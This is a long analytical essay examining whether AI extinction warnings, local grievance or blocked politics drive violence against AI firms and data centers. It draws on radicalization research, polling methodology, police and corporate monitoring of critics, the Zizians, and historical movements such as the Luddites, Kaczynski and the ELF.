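Political channels were open to opponents of data centers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 833 active opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March, up from 396 at the end of 2025. That quarter, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. This is close to the firm's 2025 total, which its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives as $152 billion in one place and at least $156 billion in another. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

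The Indianapolis shooting came six days after that quarter ended, when lawful opposition was more successful than ever before. If blocked politics were the main cause of violence, spring 2026 would be an unlikely time for it to start.

Data Center Watch sells research on the political risks of these projects, so it benefits when opposition looks strong. Its "blocked or delayed" total counts a canceled project the same as one that will open a year late. Some of the growth from 396 groups to 833 may also come from more thorough searching. But even if the true figures were half as large, opponents were blocking or delaying many projects.

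Opponents' progress appeared to slow in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports 843 groups, only ten more than in March, and says the value of blocked projects fell by about half. Opponents may have been losing ground, or they may have had fewer projects left to stop because 30 statehouses had adopted rules on where data centers can go or what they can consume. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) says that governments are increasingly acting before anyone proposes a specific project. In July, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states in a single weekend.

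Local harm could still drive opposition to data centers even though only 8% of Americans who oppose them live near one, according to an advisory firm's report cited by Fortune (2026). Someone fighting a proposed data center doesn't live near one yet, so most of the angriest people could be among the other 92%. Higher electricity prices also affect customers far from the building. And the 8% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all Americans live near a data center. If that share is 4%, opponents are twice as likely as Americans in general to live near one.

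A defender of the theory can reply that national totals don't help people whose own side lost, as the Indianapolis objectors did. President Trump has also said, according to Tom's Hardware, that communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". A resident who hears this may reasonably feel that the federal government has dismissed her concerns, even if her county board hasn't.

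National politics looks much less open than local politics. Abrams cites surveys in which 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Some of the largest tech companies together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months. AlterNet adds that Trump issued an executive order blocking state restrictions on AI. But Abrams sees a later executive order and a bipartisan House bill as signs that Washington might respond.

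So grievance and blocked politics, the two parts of the theory, apply to different people. The neighbors of data centers have the most concrete grievances, but they have had real political success. People who fear extinction have suffered no harm yet, but they want an international ban, which a county zoning board can't grant. If blocked politics makes people violent, the second group is the greater concern, although it is far smaller.

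Abrams thinks moratoriums on data centers may release some of the pressure, and Veilleux-Lepage says a pause like New York's, with published studies of water use and environmental effects, narrows the accountability gap. Veilleux-Lepage also rejects the complaint that regulation gives in to extremists. He is right that a well-justified policy doesn't become a bad one because a violent man also wanted it. But New York's pause would do little to calm someone who thinks a data center in Texas or China could kill everyone.

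### Police files on "anti-tech extremism"

These scholars recommend listening to opponents of AI, but American police agencies have been monitoring what those opponents post. In 2026 the magazine WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, which are offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. Daniel Boguslaw, who wrote the story, discusses the reports with Hedges in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*. The reports describe a new category of threat, "anti-technology extremists", and list suspicious activities that peaceful protesters could easily carry out.

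Analysts at a New York bureau wrote that the chaos AI may cause over the next five years "may fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence. Tom's Hardware objects that the documents seem to group ideologies, ordinary worries and online trolling together. The forecast has some basis, since large protests about many subjects have turned violent. But it treats protest as the first stage of an attack, and nobody has connected either April attack to a protest that turned violent.

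The clearest example comes from Philadelphia, where the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center warned police in December 2025, four months before the attacks, that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the center's analysts admitted they had no specific information about any plan in the area. Their evidence included a post by someone who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to the war on thinking machines in *Dune*. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and protest.

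The center didn't answer The Intercept's questions, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed that the document is real. This confirmation is useful because much of the other reporting on this subject comes from Boguslaw, who is openly hostile to the monitoring.

Moreno-Gama's username on PauseAI's server referred to the same fictional war from *Dune*, and in the month of the Philadelphia warning he posted that it was time to act. Such references sound like a silly thing for police to worry about, but following up every one might have led police to him, as well as to a huge number of people who had simply enjoyed the novel.

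Any broad search has this problem because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 10 million people post angrily about AI and five of them would attack someone. A search that flagged four of those five, along with 1% of everyone else, would give police about 100,000 names, or about 25,000 for each attacker. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any crime this rare.

Companies may soon receive more of this material. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months asking the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. The designation would let companies and federal police exchange more information. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports it because nearly every other critical sector now depends on AI. That dependence is a real reason to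 protect data centers from hackers and saboteurs. Boguslaw's unnamed sources predict that officials would use the designation mainly to increase surveillance of individual critics.

### What Anthropic does

AI companies also watch for threats themselves. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists, an approach he called "pre-crime". He relies mainly on a job advertisement, a podcast interview and the company's statements to other newspapers. Anthropic didn't reply to his request for comment.

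In August, Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", with terrorism, crime and "activism" among the examples. Anthropic may have meant violent activists, but the passage doesn't distinguish them from peaceful protesters. A company that wants its critics to trust it should make that distinction.

The podcast is less alarming. An Anthropic security manager described an executive's visit to a city where a protest was planned. A contractor warned the manager's team that the protest would start early, and with about an hour's notice they took the executive into a hotel by a service entrance. Nobody lost the right to protest, and avoiding a crowd is an ordinary part of executive protection. A manager's remark in the interview that the goal was to become "proactive and predictive" goes further.

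Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it follows worrying behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process", which lets it "catch escalation patterns early". The Journal reported that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company later reported to police.

This suggests that the process identifies at least some of the right people, but it omits the number of tracked people who never did anything. It is also partly circular, because Anthropic decides both whom to track and which incidents to report. The company is more likely to treat an angry message as an incident if the sender is already on its list.

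One case shows how hard it is to decide what to tell police. Anthropic reported a man to San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". The man later told the San Francisco Standard that he was joking. He had named a weapon and a target, and most people would want a company to report that, though Boguslaw presents it as a company calling the police on a frustrated customer. Boguslaw's better criticism is that Anthropic then refused to show police the messages, citing its internal policy. The refusal protected the man's privacy but left police less able to tell whether he was dangerous.

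Common Dreams quotes a legal expert who expects such reports to multiply. As AI companies become "more hated", the expert says, they will feel pressure to give police too many names, knowing that some of those people shouldn't be targets. Companies do have an incentive to over-report, because they lose very little by reporting a harmless man but would face terrible publicity if they failed to report a killer.

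### Does monitoring prevent attacks or provoke them?

The best argument for monitoring is that people who plan attacks often give some sign beforehand. Stop AI warned police and the AI companies about Sam Kirchner, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Moreno-Gama asked Stop AI whether talking about violence would get him banned. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that counterterrorism specialists have concentrated on extremists who use AI and neglected those who might target it. Companies also have a duty to protect their staff, and after April 2026 they could not credibly claim to be unaware of the risk.

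But these examples mostly support narrow monitoring for signs of violent intent. Stop AI's members knew Kirchner and reported an alleged assault and threats, not his opinions. PauseAI's moderators read Moreno-Gama's messages as he posted them and found only one ambiguous enough for a warning, so a police analyst reading the same messages would probably have seen no more. If prosecutors are right, the useful evidence was what he was doing offline, such as arranging to get a gun and kerosene. Abrams recommends that police look for signs of violent intent while politicians deal with the grievances.

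Guards protect people without examining anyone's opinions. Security staff put out the fire at Altman's gate, and others confronted the accused man at OpenAI's headquarters. But Veilleux-Lepage warns that when the most prominent people become hard to reach, violence may shift to people with less security, and a city councilman can't afford as much protection as a chief executive.

The theory of blocked politics implies that broad monitoring backfires. If police treat a protest as a sign of terrorism, protesters learn that peaceful protest is dangerous as well as slow. Moderates may drop out, leaving angrier people behind. Members of protest groups may also stop telling police about someone like Kirchner if they expect police to open files on them too, and police would then lose their best source of warnings. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage caution against equating opposition to data centers with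 extremism.

So far this is mostly inference, supported by how governments treated earlier movements. No public evidence links an attack on an AI company or official to anger about surveillance. The man accused in San Francisco allegedly acted weeks before the Philadelphia document became public.

Police and companies could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many people they flagged for violent statements, for buying weapons and for protest activity, and how many in each group turned out to have a plan. If almost no one flagged for protest activity had a plan, there would be no security reason to keep flagging people for it. It would also help to know how police first heard about the plots they stopped, because tips from friends and fellow activists would be a reason to keep those people's trust.

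Whether monitoring provokes people is harder to measure, but researchers could use the leaks of 2026 to compare threats and protest attendance before and after residents learned that police were reading their posts. Similar cities without such news could serve as a control. Attacks are too rare to study this way, so researchers would have to rely on threats, many of which are empty.

The same method would test the larger claim about blocked politics. Local boards have voted on many data centers, and some of the votes were close. Places where a project narrowly passed should otherwise resemble places where it narrowly failed. If losing makes opponents dangerous, officials should receive clearly more threats in the months after a narrow approval than after a narrow rejection.

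## Does expecting catastrophe make people violent?

People who blame the warnings, people who defend them and people who blame grievance disagree about whether expecting a catastrophe makes a person more likely to attack others. No published study seems to have tested this for AI. But researchers have spent more than twenty years studying why a few supporters of other causes turn violent, and some have run experiments on how violent language affects an audience. Some of their results are inconvenient for each side.

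### Why most people with radical opinions never act

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. They therefore use separate pyramids for opinion and action, whereas police and scholars once described radicalization as a staircase or conveyor belt that carried people from a grievance, through an ideology, to an attack. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That projects to about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had taken part in jihadist violence. Similarly, about 45% of college students report suicidal thoughts, but only 5% ever attempt suicide.

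An extinction warning could therefore move thousands of people up the opinion pyramid without producing an attacker, or produce one without changing average opinion enough to show up in a poll.

Lone actors are the hardest for this model to explain, because no friends or comrades draw them in and their beliefs seem to lead straight to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko think there may be two kinds. The "disconnected-disordered" attacker is a loner with a grievance, some experience with weapons and usually a mental health problem, much like a school shooter. Their example is Ted Kaczynski. The "caring-compelled" attacker has normal social ties but feels other people's suffering so strongly that he thinks he must act. Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to action after holding his stillborn granddaughter.

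Critics of extinction warnings should worry most about someone like Waagner, because a kind person who believes that eight billion people are about to die may feel strongly compelled to act. McCauley and Moskalenko admit that such people challenge their model, but think these cases may be rare. The accused man in San Francisco could fit either description, since his lawyer describes a young man in a mental health crisis and prosecutors describe a document about a duty to "lead by example".

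Some psychologists also claim that thinking about death makes people more supportive of violence. In experiments that McCauley and Moskalenko describe, it raised Iranian students' support for suicide attacks on the United States and American conservatives' support for extreme military measures, including atom bombs, against terrorists. Warnings that everyone will die might have a similar effect, since they remind people of death. But these experiments measured opinions, not violent acts, and when many laboratories later repeated a classic experiment in this field, they found almost no effect.

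### What goes with violence, and how strongly

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) provides much more data. It is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 127 studies, with about 350,000 participants in 20 countries, nearly all of them wealthy democracies. For each possible risk factor, it reports an average correlation, *r*, with each of three outcomes: approving of political violence, being willing to take part in it, and committing it. An *r* of 0 means no relationship and an *r* of 1 means a perfect one. Squaring *r* gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for statistically, so an *r* of .30 accounts for 9%.

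These are the factors that bear most on the argument about AI. A dash means that the meta-analysis has no combined figure.

| Factor | Approving of violence | Willing to take part | Committing violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | .04 (not significant) | – | – |
| Belief that a powerful rival group threatens one's own group's survival | .35 | .26 | – |
| Seeing others as less than human | .43 | – | – |
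| Perceived injustice | .08 | .28 | .15 |
| Belief that one's group is worse off than others | .16 | .36 | – |
| Recent job loss | – | – | .37 |
| Approving of violence | – | .48 | .30 |
| Low self-control | .25 | – | .28 |
| Criminal record | .29 | – | .35 |
| Time in prison | – | – | .63 |

General anxiety hardly matters, so there is no reason to think that anxious people as such are dangerous. But the belief that a powerful group threatens your own group's survival is more strongly associated with approval of violence than most other factors are. This belief is the closest thing in the data to an extinction warning that blames AI companies, and the association is probably the best statistical support for the critics. However, the figure for approval combines only four estimates from 1,561 people, and the studies were about hostility between human groups, such as Muslims and the West. There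 is no combined figure for whether people with this belief commit more violence.

Seeing others as less than human has an even higher correlation with approval, although the estimate comes from only 394 people and the true value could be anywhere from .01 to .72. Such views may still be relevant to the San Francisco case. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* quotes a Substack post attributed to Daniel Moreno-Gama that calls AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" and says they are "almost nothing like you". Someone could fear extinction without believing any of that. If the correlation reflects a real effect, asking campaigners to stop calling developers evil, as Zvi Mowshowitz does, would do more good than asking them to sound less alarmed in general.

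The figures also count against the theory of grievance and blocked politics. People who felt they had little political influence were not significantly more likely to approve of violence, and perceived injustice was barely related to approval. The theory fits the figures on willingness to take part better. Recent job loss has one of the higher correlations with actual violence, which would be alarming if AI put millions of people out of work, but that correlation is based on only two estimates.

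The strongest predictors of violence also predict ordinary crime. Moreno-Gama had no criminal history, according to his lawyer, so a risk assessment based on these predictors would have given him a fairly low score.

None of these correlations establishes a cause. Of the 206 samples in the meta-analysis, 186 were measured only once, so violence-prone people may have adopted the beliefs, rather than the beliefs making them violent. The ideologies were mostly Islamist or unspecified, and the search for studies ended in March 2020. Experiments would help establish cause, but they are scarce. Wolfowicz (2022) reviewed research on whether media exposure radicalizes people and found 49 observational studies and only four experiments.

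### Lone attackers and mental illness

Most of what researchers know about lone attackers comes from comparing them with terrorists who belonged to groups. *A False Dichotomy* (Corner and Gill, 2015) found that the odds of having a mental illness were 13.49 times higher for lone actors than for group members. According to HuffPost, the study compared 119 group members with 119 lone terrorists who had been convicted, or had died while committing their offenses, in the United States and Europe since 1990.

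The ratio is compatible with most lone attackers having no mental illness. It would be the same if 38 of the 119 lone actors, about a third, and four of the 119 group members had one. In a later study of 153 people who attacked alone or in pairs, more than 40% had a diagnosed disorder, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Those diagnoses ranged widely, so "mentally ill" can mean very different things in such a count.

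Violent groups may reject unstable recruits, who then have to act alone if they act at all. Reporters may also look harder for mental illness when they can't attribute an attack to a group, which would inflate the ratio. And the ratio compares two kinds of terrorist, so it doesn't measure the chance that a person with a mental illness will attack anyone, which is tiny.

Mental illness and ideology can both contribute to an attack, though people often treat them as rival explanations. In Corner and Gill's "A False Dichotomy?", lone attackers with a mental illness were about 18 times more likely than those without one to have a spouse or partner involved in a wider movement. They were also more likely to have been under recent stress or facing a change in their lives. An illness could make someone more receptive to a partner's ideas, and those ideas could then suggest whom to attack. The terrorism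 researcher Silke warns that mental illness offers a "usefully simplistic answer" that can hide more important causes.

Defenders of the warnings should therefore be careful about relying on the claim of psychosis in the San Francisco case. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't explain why the man's fears settled on AI. A man in the same condition in 1985 might have feared nuclear weapons or the CIA instead. If so, warnings affect who gets attacked more than whether anyone does, and Altman's family could still reasonably object to that effect.

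### Experiments on violent metaphors

The best experimental evidence is about tone. Before the 2010 midterm elections, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political advertisements that differed only in whether they used mild metaphors of violence, then asked them about violence against political authorities. Two of his three experiments used nationally representative samples, and the third used 384 college students. He assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups' answers reflect the wording and not the sort of people who choose to listen to angry politicians.

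The metaphors greatly increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. In the second national experiment, they had no significant effect on anyone else.

In its summary of two later experiments, the Polarization Research Lab offers one explanation, which is that aggressive people already have mental "scripts" for confrontation that other listeners lack, and a politician's talk of armies and attacks activates them. In another study, Kalmoe (2017) found that aggressive language made strong partisans with aggressive personalities more eager to take part in ordinary politics and made partisans low in aggression less eager. The average effect on an audience could therefore be positive, negative or zero, depending on who is in it, and a researcher who reported only that average might conclude that the language was harmless.

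Kalmoe's finding gives campaigners a good reason to avoid words like "war" and "enemy", since some of their audience will be young and aggressive. It is much weaker evidence against extinction warnings, because "AI could kill everyone" is a prediction rather than a metaphor, and Kalmoe didn't test predictions of disaster. He also measured what people said just after seeing an advertisement. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether it has ever led to an attack.

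In PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), 67% of Americans said that political leaders' failure to condemn violent rhetoric contributes a lot to violence. The poll measured only what people believe about the causes of violence, and many respondents were presumably thinking of the other party's leaders.

### How many people approve of violence?

There seems to be no good poll on whether Americans would approve of violence against AI companies. The nearest evidence is about political violence in general. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) surveyed 1,115 adult citizens in late April, less than three weeks after the firebombing. 5% thought politicians are sometimes justified in calling for violence against their enemies, while 84% said never and 11% weren't sure.

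Answers to survey questions about political violence depend a great deal on wording and timing. In a Marquette poll taken days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, 15% of Democrats and 12% of independents agreed that violence to achieve political goals was justified. PolitiFact quotes an expert who warns that the week's news can change how people interpret such questions. Someone asked about "violence" might picture a riot, a revolution against a dictator or a punch.

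Westwood (2021) argues that surveys have greatly exaggerated support for partisan violence, partly because they ask vague and hypothetical questions and partly because some respondents don't pay attention and click more or less at random.

Random clicking matters most when the true figure is small. Suppose that 2% of Americans approve of attacking AI executives, and that 10% of the people who take a survey answer yes or no at random. The attentive 90% would contribute 1.8 percentage points of approval, and the other 10% would contribute 5. The reported approval rate would be nearly 7%, more than three times the true rate.

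Careless respondents can even create an apparent link between fear of AI and support for violence where none exists. Suppose the same survey asks whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, a third of attentive people say yes, and fear makes no difference to whether they approve of violence. The careless respondents again pick at random. Approval would then appear to be about 9% among people who fear extinction and 6% among everyone else, because careless respondents make up a larger share of the smaller group. A newspaper could report that people who fear extinction are 50% more likely to support violence, when careless answers account for the whole difference. Westwood likewise finds that measurement error exaggerates how strongly such traits correlate with support for violence.

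Inflated polls also affect the claim that 99% of radicals never act. If most of the 5% who expressed approval in the suicide-bombing polls answered carelessly, then far fewer people really approved, and a larger share of them acted. Approval expressed in a poll would still be a poor guide to who is dangerous, but real approval would be a better guide than one would conclude from the 99% figure.

### One attacker among 80 million

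Going by the October 2026 poll, more than 80 million American adults see a high risk of human extinction from AI. One man is accused of attacking someone in the United States because of that fear. If the accusation is true, the rate is about one in 80 million.

For comparison, you would expect 80 million random Americans to commit about 3,000 or 4,000 murders a year for the usual reasons. Knowing that a stranger fears extinction from AI barely helps you predict whether he will firebomb a house.

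Many of those 80 million people probably thought about the danger only briefly. If only one in a hundred loses sleep over it, the rate among those who do is one in 800,000, which is a hundred times higher but still very low.

But a tiny rate in a huge population can still produce attacks. There has been one attacker in the three and a half years since the warnings became prominent, or about 0.3 a year. If that rate continues, the chance of at least one more attack in the next five years is about 76%. This estimate is very rough, because a single case is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 14 million to one in three billion. Even rare attacks matter, because one attack can kill many people.

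This calculation can't show whether the fear causes violence, because that would require the rate among similar people without the fear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% of adult citizens, or about 150 million people, oppose new data centers in their area. If the Indianapolis shooter was one of them, that group also includes one known attacker. The rate of known attackers would then be nearly twice as high among people who fear extinction as among opponents of data centers, but one more arrest among the opponents could reverse the order.

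### The Zizians

The deadliest events involving people who feared AI had little to do with AI companies. Outsiders gave the name "Zizians" to the circle around Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in about 2016, hoping to work on AI safety, and joined the rationalists, a community of people who try to reason more clearly, many of whom worry about AI.

LaSota believed that a superintelligence would one day decide the fate of every creature that can suffer, including animals. LaSota's circle was militantly vegan and regarded eating meat as taking part in mass murder. LaSota also taught that the two halves of a person's brain could be separate people, one good and one evil, and that nobody should ever give in to coercion, whatever the consequences. LaSota's reasoning, borrowed loosely from decision theory, was that people won't threaten someone they know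 will always fight back. By 2019 LaSota had fallen out with MIRI and its allies, and police arrested four members of the circle who were protesting in masks at a rationalist retreat.

The killings began in November 2022, when Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, was trying to evict members of the circle for unpaid rent. Tenants allegedly stabbed him repeatedly, and he shot one of them dead. Prosecutors charged two survivors with attempted murder, and with murder over their companion's death. On December 31, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another of LaSota's associates, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, Lind was stabbed to death before he could testify. Three days later, the Border Patrol agent David Maland and a member of the circle died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont.

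As of August 2025, California prosecutors had accused Maximilian Snyder of murdering Lind, and federal prosecutors had accused Teresa Youngblut of murdering Maland and were seeking the death penalty. Nobody had been charged with the Pennsylvania killings. LaSota was in custody in Maryland on trespassing and weapons charges and had not been charged with any of the killings. The status of these cases may have changed since then.

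None of the victims built AI. Where anyone has suggested a motive, it was something immediate: an eviction, a witness or a police stop. If fear of extinction had been driving the violence, AI researchers would have been obvious targets. Members knew where they worked and had protested against some of them in person, but did not attack them.

HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* mentions the Zizians at the start of its history of "anti-tech extremism". The label doesn't fit them well, because their circle included skilled programmers and expected a good superintelligence to save the animals.

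Isolation explains more than expecting catastrophe does. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that a group's rules have more power over members who have nobody else to turn to. Several of LaSota's associates had cut off their families, and the circle had broken with the rationalists, some of whom publicly warned others to stay away from it. McCauley and Moskalenko also describe the sociologist Donatella della Porta's research on underground cells in Europe, which came to care more about protecting and avenging their own members than about their original cause. If the prosecutors are right about Lind, his death fits that pattern.

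The critics still have a point. People who think the fate of the universe depends on a few clear thinkers may find it easier to abandon their families and ordinary morality, and that idea was circulating around AI safety before LaSota arrived. But thousands of other people encountered the same idea and had ordinary careers. LaSota's circle also had a leader whom members didn't question and a rule against ever backing down. A frightened person is probably safer in a large, open group that challenges his views than in a small group that shares them.

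The base-rate estimate also depends heavily on whether you count the Zizians. By August 2025, prosecutors had charged four people connected to the circle with murder. Counting those four as extinction-motivated attackers in a rationalist community of perhaps 50,000 gives a rate of one in 12,500, which is thousands of times higher than one in 80 million. The evidence so far doesn't support counting them that way.

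### Praise for the attack and the risk of imitation

Someone deciding whether to copy an attack may care less about the arguments than about how people treated the last attacker. After Sam Altman's house was firebombed in April 2026, most comments on Instagram and TikTok supported the attack, according to *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026). One person wrote, "Based do it again" ("based" is internet slang for praise). Another demanded that the police free the accused man. Duffy reports that an X user called him and Luigi Mangione "heroes". Older commentators mostly wished Altman well.

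Mangione is the best reason to take this seriously. Many people online celebrated him after the killing of Brian Thompson, and 16 months later a man who had allegedly talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" allegedly attacked one. Kaczynski has had admirers for much longer. According to HSToday, some eco-fascists call him a "saint", and a Mexican group copied his mail bombs in 2011, 15 years after his arrest.

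In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, their 2026 update of the model, McCauley and Moskalenko ask researchers to pay more attention to what people believe the public thinks, because that belief can encourage or discourage violence. A lonely young man who sees a thousand likes on a "do it again" comment may conclude that the country supports him. Judging by YouGov's figures, he would be badly wrong. People who comment on a post about an attack are self-selected, many of them are joking, and people who are appalled tend to scroll past.

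The cheering also seems to have little to do with extinction. Roytburg connects it to a generation that can't find good jobs or affordable homes, and cites a Gallup poll in which about a third of young Americans said AI makes them angry and nearly half said it makes them afraid. Alex Hanna, a researcher she interviewed, thinks most people who are angry at AI are ordinary consumers who feel that companies misled them. If so, the applause would continue even if the extinction warnings stopped. The Soufan Center finds that most of the violent rhetoric it monitors is about damaging data centers, and that local officials often get abuse as well.

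So far the praise has led to no known copycat attack, but six months without one is only mildly reassuring, because the firebombing came 16 months after Thompson's killing.

### What would settle the question

Attacks are too rare to study directly, but researchers could repeat Kalmoe's experiment with extinction warnings. They could randomly assign people to read a warning that ends by suggesting a lawful action, the same warning without the suggestion, a version that calls named executives murderers, or an article on an unrelated topic. They would then ask whether people approved of specific acts, such as setting fire to an executive's house, and exclude anyone who failed an attention check. If the warning without the suggestion raised approval above the level among people who read the unrelated article, the critics would be right at least about its effect on opinion. If only the version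 that calls executives murderers raised approval, the critics would be right that tone matters but wrong that the warning itself increases approval.

The study would need about 3,800 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in approval from 2% to 3%, and about 19,000 in each group to detect the same rise among only the most aggressive fifth. AI companies and advocacy groups could easily afford to fund it together, though neither should control the results.

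Such an experiment would measure only opinion. To study action, researchers would have to compare attackers with people who shared their beliefs but stayed peaceful. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study that did this with 58 jihadist terrorists and 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. Both groups distrusted the government and felt excluded, but the nonviolent radicals were more likely to have jobs and to have taken part in political protest. Researchers can't repeat this study for AI with only one accused man. If there are ever more attackers, the natural comparison group would be people who posted on the same servers and expected the same catastrophe.

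Until then, the most useful evidence may come out in Moreno-Gama's case, which could show whether he was interested in killing someone before he read about AI. If he was, the warnings gave him a target at most. If he showed no such interest until he came to expect extinction, his case would be the critics' best example yet, although his medical records would still have to rule out an illness that began at the same time.

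## What earlier movements against technology and industry show

The case against one man is not enough to show whether fear of extinction leads to violence, so scholars look to earlier campaigns against machines, laboratories and power stations. In *Beyond Misuse* (April 2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage finds three things common to several of these campaigns. People thought a technology was doing concentrated harm, they thought official channels were closed, and they could see who was responsible. He thinks AI may be the next target of such a campaign.

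He chose cases that turned violent, so his list can't show how often fear of a technology leads to violence. In the 1970s many people feared that gene splicing would create new diseases. Scientists paused some of the work themselves, a city council in Massachusetts suspended more of it, and no campaign of violence followed. The movement against nuclear weapons and nuclear power is an even better comparison because its members, like people alarmed about AI, feared human extinction.

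### Machine-breakers in England

The Luddites were English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811, mostly because employers were using them to cut wages and replace skilled men. Veilleux-Lepage notes that they destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months. They had a better claim than any later movement discussed here to have run out of lawful options, since few of them could vote, trade unions were illegal, and a bill to regulate the hosiery trade failed in the House of Lords in 1812.

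The Luddites attacked people as well as machines. In April 1812 the defenders of a Yorkshire mill shot two attackers dead, and later that month Luddites ambushed and killed William Horsfall, who owned another mill. Parliament had already made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for Horsfall's murder. Some employers had raised pay for a while, but mechanization continued.

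The farm laborers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more effect. Veilleux-Lepage cites research by economic historians that found the riots significantly delayed the spread of threshing machines in the affected counties. The rioters killed nobody, but the courts hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Threshing machines were easy to give up, since farmers could go back to hiring men with flails.

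### Kaczynski and his imitators

Ted Kaczynski feared the loss of human freedom, not extinction. According to HSToday, he argued that people are biologically incapable of adapting to industrial society, and that technology had become a system that enslaved even those who seemed to run it. Between 1978 and 1995, his 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23. The dead were the owner of a computer store, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. By his own theory, none of them controlled the system he opposed. He wrote in his manifesto that he had killed people to get his message before the public.

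The Washington Post printed Ted Kaczynski's manifesto in 1995 under threat of more bombs, but industrial society carried on as before. His brother recognized the writing and told the FBI. Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor at Berkeley, so he had better access than most people to lawful ways of making an argument.

Kaczynski's following came late. He said he had no one willing to spend substantial time doing research for him until 2011. According to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), Mauro Lubrano compared an anti-tech extremist who ignores Kaczynski to a communist who ignores Marx. In April 2026, Italian police arrested an influencer in Rome who promoted a return to nature. He is accused of planning Kaczynski-inspired attacks on technology targets, according to tportal's Croatian report *Mislili su da znaju sve opasnosti AI-a*.

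The Mexican group Individualists Tending toward the Wild, usually known by its Spanish initials, ITS, is Ted Kaczynski's most violent imitator. In August 2011 one of its bombs exploded in the hands of Armando Herrera Corral, a professor at the Tec de Monterrey university. The authorities defused a second device at another university the next day, according to Americas Quarterly's *Rogue Group Attacks Nanotechnology in Mexico*. The group was targeting research on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In its early statements, it warned that machines of that size might copy themselves out of control, which is quite close to warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

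But ITS soon came to want a catastrophe. HSToday reports that it declared war on the human race, welcomed Covid-19 because it damaged society, and admitted that it had no hope of winning. Kaczynski repudiated ITS in 2012. Other extremists had done the same by 2016, and the members who remained became even more radical. There is no sign that ITS slowed nanotechnology. It is a poor model for people who want to prevent human extinction, since it would welcome extinction, but like the Zizians it shows that a small group can become more radical after everyone else has rejected it.

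### Arson for animals and forests

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) had no leaders or membership lists, and anyone who followed their guidelines could act in their name. *The Earth Liberation Front 1997–2002*, Pickering's collection of ELF documents, opens with the ELF's guidelines, which were to do as much economic damage as possible to those who profit from destroying nature and to take every precaution against harming any animal, human or not.

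Many of these activists expected disaster. HSToday describes an apocalyptic strain in radical environmentalism whose followers were convinced that environmental collapse was coming. They also had peaceful options, and other environmentalists were using lawsuits and the Endangered Species Act to stop logging in the same forests.

In February 2002, *Testimony of James F. Jarboe, Domestic Terrorism Section* gave Congress the FBI's estimate that the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front had committed more than 600 criminal acts in the United States since 1996 and caused over $43 million in damage. The average of about $72,000 an act is misleading because a single attack, on the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998, caused $12 million of the damage, more than a quarter of the total.

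Lewis (2005), in *Statement of John E. Lewis*, told senators that animal rights and environmental extremists had claimed credit for more than 1,200 criminal incidents between January 1990 and June 2004. Five days later, the FBI's *When Talk Turns to Terror* (2005) said the extremists had "committed" 1,200 crimes, not just claimed credit for them. HSToday counts only 189 vandalism and arson attacks by the two fronts in more than three decades. The threat looks about six times as large by the FBI's figure, but both figures could be right, because the FBI's covers more groups and many lesser crimes, such as releasing mink from farms.

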